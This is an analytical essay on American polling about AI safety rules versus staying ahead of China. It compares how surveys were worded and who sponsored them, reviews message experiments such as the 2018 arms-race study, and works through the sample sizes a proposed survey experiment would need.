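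A person who thinks China is already ahead might decide that America can't delay any longer, or that the race is lost and America may as well have good safety rules. Pew's figures by group offer a little evidence on how people respond. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that China was ahead (43% against 30%), and women more likely than men (41% against 31%). Yet Democrats and women cared less about leading. So believing that China is ahead doesn't make everyone want to catch up, although it could still have that effect on some people within each group.

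### How leading ranks against other goals

People can rate almost anything as important if a pollster asks about it by itself, so comparing AI leadership with other things they want from AI policy is more useful. In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults how important several goals should be in the US government's approach to AI (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

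About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting American workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Most also gave this rating to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, and about half gave it to promoting innovation. Competing with China ranked last, at slightly under half.

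That last figure is close to the 43% in Pew's survey, which used the same two labels, so the two polls support each other. It is also notable because the poll took place in the month Trump rejected a slowdown, when the race was getting heavy news coverage.

Republicans rated competition with other countries higher than Democrats did, but the two groups gave human control similar ratings. Many Republicans who want to lead are also uneasy about the pace. Labow reports that 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States. Only 8% of all adults thought it was developing too slowly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public wants to win whatever the consequences.

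An earlier survey found a similar order of priorities. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported in March that support for AI guardrails and for protecting copyright was more widespread than the belief that America must lead China in technology. The survey was commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations. The coalition's members include actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens, so it had an interest in showing that voters care about copyright. The article gives no percentages in its text, and the question about China concerned technology in general. The survey would be weak evidence alone, but AP-NORC, which has no such stake, found that human control ranked well above competition.

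People can want the United States to lead in AI and also want it to work with other countries. Most Americans seem to prefer working with allies, though many politicians talk about the race as if the country were competing alone. Vigers and Lall report that when Gallup asked how the United States should develop its AI, 42% preferred working with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19% preferred a small group of the closest allies, and only 14% wanted the country to work independently. Even among Republicans, just 19% chose working independently.

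The AP-NORC ranking is limited because people rated each goal separately and could call all of them extremely important. If eight in ten rate human control highly and slightly under half rate competing with China highly, at least a quarter of Americans must rate both highly. These people are the natural audience for the race argument, because it implies that they can't have both. Their ratings don't show which goal they would give up. When an April 2026 survey made voters choose, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

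## What do people choose when safety rules are set against beating China?

When pollsters make Americans choose between AI safety rules and a lead over China, most choose the rules. The size of the majority varies a lot, though, and one poll found a clear majority for the lead over China. Much of the variation seems to come from how the pollsters worded the options.

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, ran an early poll on this question in June 2024. TIME reported that three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. On a separate question that named China, half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted it to build one as fast as possible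 and gain a decisive advantage over Beijing.

NetChoice's *National Antitrust Survey*, which the polling firm Echelon Insights conducted in February 2025, found the opposite majority. NetChoice is a technology trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta. 61% of voters said the Trump administration should prioritize helping American tech compete with rivals like China, while 22% preferred new regulations on technology companies.

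Change Research, a polling company that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, found majorities for stricter AI rules in March 2025 and again in April 2026. Fox News found an even larger majority for caution in December 2025 (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). The closest result came from Napolitan News Service (2026), which asked voters whether loose or strict regulation was the bigger risk.

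| Date | Sponsor | Sample | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | AI Policy Institute | 1,040 Americans | "taking a careful controlled approach" / moving "as fast as possible to be the first country" with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose careful |
| June 2024 | AI Policy Institute | Same | Enforcing "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements" so that no country builds powerful AI / building it fast to outpace China | 50% / 23% |
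| February 2025 | NetChoice | 1,006 likely voters | Helping American tech "compete in the world with rivals like China" / "putting new regulations on technology companies", even if the country becomes less competitive | 61% / 22% |
| March 2025 | Change Research | 2,299 registered voters | Stricter AI rules at home, even if American companies become less competitive globally / no stricter rules | Majority for stricter rules |
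| December 2025 | Fox News | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks / rapid development "to stay ahead of countries like China" | About 80% / 20% |
| March 2026 | Napolitan News Service | 1,000 registered voters | Bigger risk: "limited government regulation" / strict regulations that "might allow countries like China" to lead | 43% / 33% |
| April 2026 | Change Research | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter AI rules, even if that means "potentially ceding the lead in AI to China" / no stricter rules | Majority for stricter rules |

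Change Research's article summarises its questions and gives no percentages for the answers, so its majorities could be 52% or 72%. It does report that in April 2026 more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even though the question mentioned a possible loss to China.

### Two majorities, five weeks apart

NetChoice polled voters in February 2025 and Change Research in late March, so opinion had little time to change between the polls. Both pollsters also described much the same drawback of regulation, that American companies would become less competitive abroad. Most of Change Research's respondents accepted that drawback, while most of NetChoice's did not. Mentioning lost competitiveness therefore can't by itself explain why the two majorities disagreed.

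The subject of the question probably mattered more. Change Research asked about rules for AI, while NetChoice introduced its question with the words "antitrust and competition" and asked about technology companies in general. Americans like those companies much more than they like AI. In NetChoice's survey, 77% had a favourable view of Google and 76% of Amazon. NetChoice had also just asked people how useful they found Amazon, Google, YouTube and Instagram, and 80% had called Google's services extremely or very useful. As in Druckman's story about Communist reporters, respondents already had a particular consideration in mind when they reached the key question.

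The options were also unbalanced. One offered help for the tech industry "and consumers" with no stated downside. The regulation option came with a downside and didn't explain what the regulations were for, so respondents couldn't tell whether they would stop someone building a bioweapon or change the fees in an app store.

A later question in the same survey gives some idea of how much this mattered. NetChoice first showed respondents five statements that praised American technology companies or criticised antitrust lawsuits, and none on the other side. It then asked whether more aggressive antitrust enforcement was in America's best interest, without mentioning China or any cost, and 44% said no while 37% said yes. The comparison is rough because antitrust enforcement and "new regulations" are different things, but the 39-point lead on the earlier question had shrunk to 7 points, even though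 respondents had heard only one side in between. The 61% is therefore a poor guide to how many voters would give up AI safety rules to beat China.

### How the wording moves the answer

Pollsters can word a question so that fear of China is a reason to choose either speed or caution. Fox News tied China to rapid development, which gave voters worried about China a reason to choose it. The AI Policy Institute's first 2024 question gave such voters a reason to choose caution, because it described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Respondents seem to have wanted that kind of protection, since 63% in the same poll said it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries like China, and 14% disagreed.

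It also matters whether a pollster writes "careful" or "regulation", because hardly anyone wants careless AI development but plenty of people dislike government rules. The Fox News poll is strong evidence that voters want caution, but much weaker evidence that they want government oversight. About 80% of voters favoured a careful approach, but when asked who should oversee AI, only 61% named a part of government: 26% chose the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Another 28% chose the tech industry, and about one in ten didn't want regulation at all. So at least 19% of voters favoured careful development but didn't choose a government body to oversee it. Women and younger voters were more likely than men and older voters to favour a slow pace, yet they were also inclined to let the industry monitor itself.

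A September 2025 poll for the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), found a similar gap. In it, 76% of adults said AI companies should have to prove their systems are safe before release, but only 54% chose "more government oversight, even if it means slower AI progress". The mention of slower progress must explain some of the difference, but the word "government" probably does too.

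Pollsters differ in whether they present the loss to China as certain or possible. Change Research's 2026 question described "potentially" ceding the lead, and Napolitan News Service wrote that strict rules "might" let China lead. A voter who thinks safety testing takes two weeks can accept that risk without feeling they have given anything up. NetChoice's wording, "even if it makes the country and our tech companies less competitive abroad", comes closer to describing a definite loss. None of the pollsters said how long the delay would be or how far ahead China would get, so their results don't show how much delay or lost ground people would accept for safety.

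Some voters may also reject the idea that more AI helps America against China. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in early 2026 only 5% of adults expected AI to have a positive impact on "U.S. competition with China" over the next ten years, while 43% expected a negative one and 30% weren't sure. A "negative impact" could mean that America falls behind or that the rivalry becomes more dangerous, but on either reading few people expected AI to help America win.

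Pollsters also decide which options to present with a downside. NetChoice and Change Research mentioned one only for regulation, which should have reduced support for it. Change Research's majority for regulation is therefore more impressive than its missing percentages might suggest. Fox News gave a benefit for each option and no explicit downside for either. Demand Progress gave a downside for both, which is the fairest design.

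Support for an option can change with the alternative, even when the option itself is worded the same way. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. 57% chose to ban a local data centre when the alternative was to allow one with no AI-specific rules, but 38% chose the ban when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. The ban was described in the same words both times. A pollster could presumably shift answers about China in the same way, by making the option of racing more reckless or more sensible.

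### One question, written twice

Take the invented bill again, with its outside tests and two-month delay. A pollster who supports the bill might ask:

> Should the government make sure that powerful AI is tested for dangers before release, or should companies rush out untested AI to stay ahead of countries like China?

A pollster who opposes it might ask:

> Should the government help American companies and consumers stay ahead of China in AI, or should it impose new regulations on those companies even if China takes the lead?

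Both questions describe the same bill and the same two-month delay. The first explains the purpose of testing and mentions a danger of racing. The second gives a purpose for racing, calls testing "new regulations" without saying what they are for, and presents the delay as a Chinese lead. Many people could choose testing in the first question and beating China in the second without changing their minds, because the two questions describe the bill's effects so differently.

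A more balanced version would state both costs and treat both as uncertain:

> Should the government require outside tests, even if a two-month delay might help China catch up, or should it leave testing to the companies, even if they might release something dangerous?

It should also let people say they aren't sure. In the Fox News poll, the two options add up to about 100%, so almost everyone chose one of them. In the Napolitan News Service poll, nearly a quarter chose neither. If undecided people tend to pick the option that sounds prudent when they have to answer, some of the 80% who chose "careful" have no real view.

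### Asking about rules without China

Large majorities support AI rules when pollsters don't mention China. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a late September poll, found that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. On the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Quinnipiac's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a separate poll of registered voters that month, found that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails.

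Other polls also found majority support for stronger AI regulation. In Annenberg's survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, while 8% said it had done too much. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 65% preferred a required review of advanced AI and 22% preferred a voluntary one. That result is directly relevant to the arrangement Trump announced in September 2026, in which AI companies agreed to voluntary safety measures instead of new federal rules.

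In a Quinnipiac poll of adults, 86% supported "independent safety standards" when the question didn't mention China. Napolitan News Service asked registered voters to compare two risks, one of which was "strict government regulations", in a question that did mention China, and 43% picked loose regulation as the bigger risk. The 43-point gap can't be attributed to the race frame alone, because the polls also differ in their dates, samples, answer options and the rules they asked about, and any of these could have affected the result.

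Two polls that don't mention China show how large such differences can be. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules (Vigers and Lall). Demand Progress offered nearly the same trade-off that year, with a downside stated for each option, and 54% chose oversight while 23% chose speed. The 26-point difference in support for rules can't come from talk of a race with China, since neither poll used it. Gallup's phrase "rules for AI safety and data security" sounds more appealing than "government oversight", and far more of Demand Progress's respondents answered "unsure". A similar gap between a poll that mentions China and one that doesn't is therefore weak evidence that mentioning China changed people's answers.

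The two Fox News polls are the most closely matched, because the same two firms, one Democratic and one Republican, ran both with similar samples. In December 2025, respondents chose careful development over staying ahead of China by about 80% to 20%. In May 2026, Fox News asked what AI regulation should prioritise, and voters chose protecting the public interest over promoting innovation by 80% to 19% (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). The similar results suggest that adding China makes no difference.

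The results by age are evidence against it. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than voters over 65 to favour the careful option. In May, 66% of voters under 30 chose protecting the public, compared with 88% of those 65 and over. The age pattern reversed while the totals stayed the same. Perhaps China drew older voters towards speed, or perhaps younger voters like the word "innovation". The age groups in a poll of 1,000 people are small, and the two polls were five months apart, so these results aren't enough to establish the reason. They do show that two polls can have the same total even when the results for different groups have moved a lot in opposite directions.

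None of these polls was a survey experiment, which would be needed to measure how mentioning China changes people's answers. America's New Majority Project came closer in 2023, when it asked the same people the same question before and after a prompt about China.

### The argument without its author

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws, tested the industry's message differently. In a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, it showed voters quotations about AI from five public figures, in random order and without names, and asked whether they agreed. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports the results.

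In one quotation, David Sacks said America must "do everything we can to help our companies win". He also called for less red tape and for America to have the most AI infrastructure and be the easiest place in the world to build it. 35% of voters agreed, 21% disagreed and 44% did neither.

Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are sceptical of "accelerationism", the view that AI should advance as fast as possible. Sacks's statement did win less agreement than some of the others. Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment" won 60% agreement, and Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man won 44%. But five voters agreed with Sacks's statement for every three who disagreed, so it's odd to call them sceptical of it. The Pope's quotation is also an unfair standard, since agreeing with it commits the reader to nothing and hardly anyone is against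 moral discernment.

The investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation did worse than Sacks's statement, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. A statement by OpenAI's Sam Altman, which stressed faster scientific progress, did slightly better than Sacks's, with 38% agreeing and 18% disagreeing. Sacks's statement about national companies winning therefore came second of the three in favour of AI.

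Sacks's quotation is also an imperfect test of the race argument. It doesn't mention China, and it combines helping companies, cutting red tape and building infrastructure, so people could reject it only because they don't want a data centre nearby. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% said they would oppose a data centre in their community, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

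NetChoice tested a similar message that mentioned China. It told voters that Vice President JD Vance wanted American dominance in AI and had criticised regulations that stopped American companies competing with countries like China. Voters agreed by 59% to 26%. Only 35% agreed with Sacks in the other survey, but 44% of its respondents took no side, compared with 15% of NetChoice's. Among people who took a side, about seven in ten agreed with Vance and a little over six in ten with Sacks. Most of the gap therefore comes from how many people stayed neutral, and the rest could reflect the mention of China, Vance's name or the different samples.

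People can agree with these messages and still be part of the majorities that support safety rules. Sacks's statement involves no trade-off, so a person could want less red tape for data centres and still want every powerful model tested. Asking people whether they agree with half of the race argument shows how appealing it sounds, but it takes a forced-choice question to show whether they would put it ahead of something else.

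The institute also ran a survey experiment on votes. It randomly told each person that a Democratic or Republican candidate held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Republican voters nationally were fairly neutral about limits on state laws, but in Michigan and Louisiana many said they would turn against a candidate who supported them. Toscano and Stone advise treating people's reports of how they would vote cautiously. Still, the experiment suggests that candidates can safely support oversight when nobody brings up China, though an opponent in a real campaign could bring it up.

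### Who paid for the polls

Several of these sponsors wanted a particular answer. NetChoice represents companies that would have to obey new regulations. The AI Policy Institute and Demand Progress campaign for more oversight, and the Institute for Family Studies had publicly warned against blocking state AI laws. A sponsor can get a result that helps its case without falsifying anything, by choosing the answer options and deciding which results to publicise.

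Polls from both sides worded the opposing position unfavourably. When NetChoice asked what the government's most important goals for the tech industry should be, the pro-regulation options included "Pass European-style rules" and "Break up the American tech industry", which 10% and 7% of respondents chose. The AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey found 78% support for mandatory safety standards and 8% for no regulation, but its no-regulation option placed all responsibility for AI on the people who use it, which is not how most industry lobbyists would defend their position. Toscano and Stone cite some respondents' complaints of a bias towards AI as evidence of neutrality, but people who hate AI might make that complaint even if a survey were slanted against it.

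Polls from sponsors with less at stake lean towards safety. Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Fox News all found large majorities for caution or more regulation. Gallup found 80% for keeping safety rules in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against China. That result deserves extra weight because the group had, if anything, an interest in the opposite one.

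But most of these polls don't mention China, and Fox News set China against "careful" development instead of regulation. Of the polls by sponsors without an obvious stake, only the one by Napolitan News Service set government regulation directly against a Chinese lead, and it found 43% to 33%, with many undecided. This is only one poll, and it has flaws. For instance, someone could think strict regulation is the bigger risk and still favour moderate rules. Still, it suggests that the public prefers regulation to beating China, but by much less than 80% to 20%.

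### People who want both

Many Americans want both safety rules and a lead over China, a view that a forced-choice question can't record. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, according to Claims Journal, and 86% supported safety standards that might slow AI down. Even with the smallest possible overlap, 55% of respondents held both views. Claims Journal notes that the poll leaves it unclear how people rank the two.

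Change Research also found in March 2025 that most voters supported keeping America's lead in AI and slowing China's progress, and that most preferred stricter rules at home. When people who want both have to choose one, a poll records the same answer whether they favor the rules slightly or strongly. Those who favor them only slightly might change their minds after seeing one persuasive advertisement.

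Voters can also find arguments against regulation convincing and still support it. In summer 2025 the Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, gave 1,202 adults arguments about a proposal to make AI programs pass a government test before they help make life-changing decisions, such as in healthcare or hiring. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against such rules convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. The group nevertheless concluded that the public was warier of unconstrained AI than of government regulation.

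When pollsters offer a middle option, people tend to choose it. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, mandatory standards beat a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, and also beat no regulation. Daniel Colson, the institute's executive director, told TIME two years earlier that voters wanted a "third way" between stopping AI development and giving the industry free rein. The institute has an interest in claiming that voters want this, and it wrote the survey's middle option.

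## Do people change their minds after hearing the race argument?

Some people probably do, but no survey experiment seems to have measured how many. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly varied whether people heard the race argument and then measured their support for oversight of AI developers in their own country. The available evidence comes from an older experiment on military spending, a poll that asked the same people twice, and recent experiments with other messages about AI.

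### Near misses

Betai and Chen (2025), two researchers at George Washington University, registered the closest design, *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, in December 2025. They planned to give people one of six short lessons about AI, or none, and then ask about topics including their support for government regulation of AI. One lesson covers both geopolitical competition and global inequality in AI, so it would be hard to tell which subject had changed people's answers. No results have appeared. They will reveal little about American voters because the trial mainly recruits online workers and freelancers in low- and middle-income countries. A freelancer in Kenya, for example, would read about competition between the great powers, not an argument that Kenya must beat China.

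One experiment did test the effect of reminding people about the race, but in China. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, researchers randomly reminded some internet users of the competition with the United States in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies. The increase was larger among men and university graduates, and the researchers think nationalism is the likely reason. That fits the idea that people in a race come to see their country's companies as part of their own side.

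However, someone could gladly help a company by sharing data and still want inspectors in its laboratory. The groups were also small. The registered plan, *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception*, called for about 250 to 300 people in each, enough to detect a large effect but not to measure its size precisely.

Other recent studies either use a relevant framing or measure support for AI rules, but not both. Cheng (2026), in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, examines whether nationalism makes people reject foreign AI and support domestic AI, but not whether it makes them oppose rules for domestic developers. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial registered in June 2026, measures support for AI regulation, but its messages concern jobs and wealth. The conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* varied the features of the rules, not the reasons for having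 them.

Focus groups suggest that some voters raise the race argument on their own. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals rated messages about AI risk as they listened. Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Focus groups are too small to show how common that worry is, but these show that it doesn't come only from lobbyists.

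### The 2018 arms race experiment

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the best-known experiment on the subject, surveying 2,000 American adults in 2018 and publishing the results in January 2019. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports their findings.

Everyone in the survey first read that, according to "leading analysts", an "AI arms race" was beginning. The United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. A quarter of the respondents read nothing else. The others also read one of three messages, whose full texts are in Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*:

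- The pro-national message said some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China, and to work with American technology companies, particularly on military systems. It quoted a leaked memo that compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they couldn't control, with catastrophic accidents as a result. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
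- The common-humanity message gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation and also that researchers could create AI "for the good of the world".

Respondents then rated how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

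| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Invest more: average score (-2 to +2) | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 0.61 | 49% | 16% |
| Pro-national | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 0.45 | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 0.60 | 51% | 15% |

The pro-national message is the closest of the three to the race argument, and it had little effect. Support for military investment was a point lower among people who read it than among people who read no message, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

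### What the "27%" means

Only the war-risk message had a clear effect. The share of Americans who agreed with military investment fell by only three points, from 49% to 46%. The Center for the Governance of AI states that the message reduced agreement "by 27%", which could be misread to mean that more than a quarter of Americans changed their minds.

The 27% is a relative fall in the average score. The researchers coded "strongly agree" as 2, "somewhat agree" as 1, "neither" as 0, "somewhat disagree" as -1, and "strongly disagree" as -2. They gave people who answered "don't know" the overall average, as the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A* explains. Applying this scoring to the published percentages gives an average of about 0.614 without a message and 0.446 with the war-risk message. The difference is 0.168, which is 27% of 0.614.

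A percentage like this depends on where the scale starts. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been about 3.61 and 3.45, and the same change would have been a drop of less than 5%. The change in points is more informative. The average fell by 0.17 on a scale four points long, mostly because fewer people agreed strongly (23% to 18%) and more people disagreed (14% to 20%).

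Even this effect may be partly due to chance. The experiment tested three messages on two statements, and if none of the messages had worked, there would still have been roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one of the six comparisons passed the usual test of significance. The common-humanity message began with exactly the same warning about uncontrollable weapons, but it had almost no effect on views of military investment. Musk's talk of a world war may have frightened people, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have reassured them, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations from chance.

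### Spending isn't oversight

The experiment measured support for military spending and for cooperation with China, but not for testing, liability or any other check on American developers. A person could want a bigger Pentagon AI budget and also want the government to test every model OpenAI releases.

The statement about military investment comes close to the subject of concentrated power, since one of its examples is collaboration with American technology companies. But it leaves out who would supervise the collaboration. Another example is research funding for universities, so some people may have agreed because they like universities.

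A more basic problem is that all 2,000 people read that an arms race was beginning, including those who received no further message. The experiment therefore can't measure the effect of hearing about a race, only the effect of an extra argument on people who have already heard about one.

The groups were also small, at about 500 people each. If the pro-national message had changed the share who agreed by five points, comparing those shares would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Most respondents had presumably thought little about AI in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so they might have been easier to persuade than people are now, or less interested in the subject.

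The most useful finding may be that the two answers were almost unrelated. Their correlation was -0.05, on a scale where -1 would mean that the more people liked one policy, the less they liked the other, and 0 would mean no relationship. So Americans hardly treated military investment and cooperation with China as alternatives, even though each statement mentioned a downside.

Among people who read the war-risk message, the correlation between support for racing and support for cooperating was -0.12, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. The researchers conclude that the message made people more likely to see the two policies as mutually exclusive. They may be right, but -0.12 is very weak, and with groups of this size it isn't clearly different from the -0.06 among people who read no message. The race argument depends on persuading people that they have to choose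 between safety and the lead, but in this experiment, people who had just read the message mostly didn't see a choice between racing and cooperating.

### Asking the same people twice

A 2023 poll by America's New Majority Project is more relevant because it covered limits on AI development in the United States. At first, 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. Republicans and Democrats gave nearly identical answers.

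The pollsters then asked about China. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home, and 74% didn't trust the party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. After respondents had considered the threat from China, the pollsters returned to the original question, and 50% supported limits while 33% supported speed.

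The lead for limits therefore fell from 47 points to 17. That 30-point drop makes the change look about twice as large as it was, because each person who switches sides takes one vote from limits and adds one to speed. The totals are consistent with about one person in seven switching from limits to speed and a few more becoming undecided, which is still a big change for a few survey questions to produce.

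Like any poll that asks the same question twice, this one can't show how much of the change the argument itself caused. If support would have fallen by five points just because people answered twice, for example, only 11 of the 16 points would be due to the argument about China. Some respondents may also have wanted their final answer to fit what they had just said about the Chinese Communist Party, even if the argument had no lasting effect on them.

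The design could also hide part of the effect, because people like to appear consistent and someone persuaded by the argument might still repeat their original answer. But the pollsters openly invited people to reconsider, which should have weakened that tendency. The question about trust also pushed people away from the limits, since it reminded them that a treaty might fail and gave them no reason to keep the limits. On balance, 16 points probably overestimates the effect of the argument itself.

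The poll is better evidence of how much support for limits remains after people hear the race argument. Just before answering, respondents heard about the threat from China and no opposing argument, yet 50% still favoured limits and 33% favoured speed. Since 43% agreed that China leading was the greater risk, at least 10% of Americans must have agreed with that claim but not chosen speed.

America's New Majority Project similarly concludes that the Chinese threat can "soften" support for restrictions, and that rapid development is still a minority position. The group warns that limits on American AI might let China take the lead, so it had no obvious reason to play down the shift in opinion.

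### How far do other messages move people?

Recent experiments with other messages about AI suggest how much a single text can change opinions on regulation. In the largest, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to see either no statement or one of three statements by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of AI and automation. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to keep the country at the cutting edge. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two.

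Respondents then answered a yes-or-no question about whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. Among those who read no statement, 64% said yes. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 points, while the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 and the balanced one by 4.0. Respondents had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing, so these effects are for people who had absorbed it. Someone half-watching an advertisement would presumably be swayed less.

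Support for specific constraints on big technology companies, including stronger regulation and breaking up monopolies, rose slightly after all three statements, even the optimistic one, although the increase was only marginally statistically significant. So a message can reduce support for "intervention" in general without reducing support for a specific rule. The same could be true of the race argument.

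Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a similar experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI saves energy and helps cut emissions, while others read that it uses as much electricity as whole countries. The messages strongly affected people's beliefs. On a scale from -100 to 100, the positive message made expectations of AI's environmental impact about 21 points more positive, and the negative message made them about 29 points more negative.

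Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies moved only about a fifth as far. It fell by 4.2 points after the positive message and rose by 5.4 after the negative one, again on a 200-point scale. According to the paper's abstract, the positive message lowered support for regulation, but that drop wasn't significant at the usual 5% level. The rise was significant only because the researchers had decided in advance to test for movement in one direction, which is legitimate but makes significance easier to reach.

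The one large change was in support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling systems, which rose by about 15 points after people read the positive message. That message described how AI makes buildings more efficient, and messages seem to change opinions most when the policy closely matches what people have just read. If so, a race message should raise support for spending on American AI more than it lowers support for safety tests, unless it explains why the tests would make America lose its lead.

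News about jobs doesn't have a large effect on attitudes to AI rules either. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* tested articles about technology's impact on different kinds of work and found "only modest responsiveness" on average.

A reasonable guess from these studies is that one race message would lower support for oversight by two to seven points. The lower figure comes from the optimistic statement, which shifted opinion in the same direction as the race argument. But the race argument is also a warning, and in the economic experiment the pessimistic statement shifted opinion more than twice as much as the optimistic one. A message about a threat from China might therefore lower support more than a promise of prosperity would.

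An effect of this size would matter more on questions where opinion is closely divided. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards, and losing seven points would still leave 79%. But if five points moved from the larger side to the smaller in the Napolitan News Service poll, its 43% to 33% result would become a tie.

Effects like these may not last long. Battiston and colleagues interviewed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups, either on intervention in general or on any particular policy. With roughly 750 people in each group, they could easily have missed a remaining effect of two or three points, but a single reading apparently made little lasting difference. None of these experiments measured the effect of repeating the message, as a campaign could do every week for a year.

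### The missing test

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would randomly divide American adults into two groups and give each a short text. The comparison group might read:

Companies are investing heavily in AI, which people use for writing, research and programming. Analysts expect its use to grow over the next few years.

The other group would read the race argument:

> The United States and China are competing to build the most advanced AI. American officials say the United States is less than a year ahead and that the winner will gain great economic and military power.

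Both groups would then say whether they favour the invented testing law, with its two-month delay. The race text leaves out the cost of testing so that any effect comes from the race argument alone. Politicians usually mention both, so researchers could add one group that reads about both and another that reads only about the cost.

The number of people depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose half the comparison group favours the law and the race text changes that by five points. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that if the effect is real, the study will detect it four times out of five. For a 5% significance test, the number needed in each group is

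n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

The 1.96 comes from the significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The two 0.5s are the shares for and against the law, and the 0.05 is the effect. A 50% starting point requires the largest sample, because opinions vary most when people are evenly split. If 70% favoured the law at the start, about 1,320 people per group would be enough.

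Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A five-point effect may be optimistic, so the study may need to be larger.

| What the study should detect | People per group | Total for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| A 5-point effect | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| A 3-point effect | 4,360 | 8,720 |
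| A 2.6-point effect, as in the optimistic economic statement | 5,800 | 11,600 |
| A 5-point difference between the effects in two equal subgroups | 6,280 | 12,560 |

The last row matters because many people will want to know whether the argument works better on Republicans than on Democrats. If the argument lowers support by 7.5 points among Republicans and 2.5 among Democrats, the average effect and the gap between the parties are both five points, but the gap is much harder to detect. Each party makes up only half the sample, so each party's effect is less certain, and the gap combines the uncertainty of both. Detecting it takes about four times as many people in total as detecting the average effect. Readers should therefore be suspicious of a difference between the parties found in a survey of 3,000 people, unless the difference is very large.

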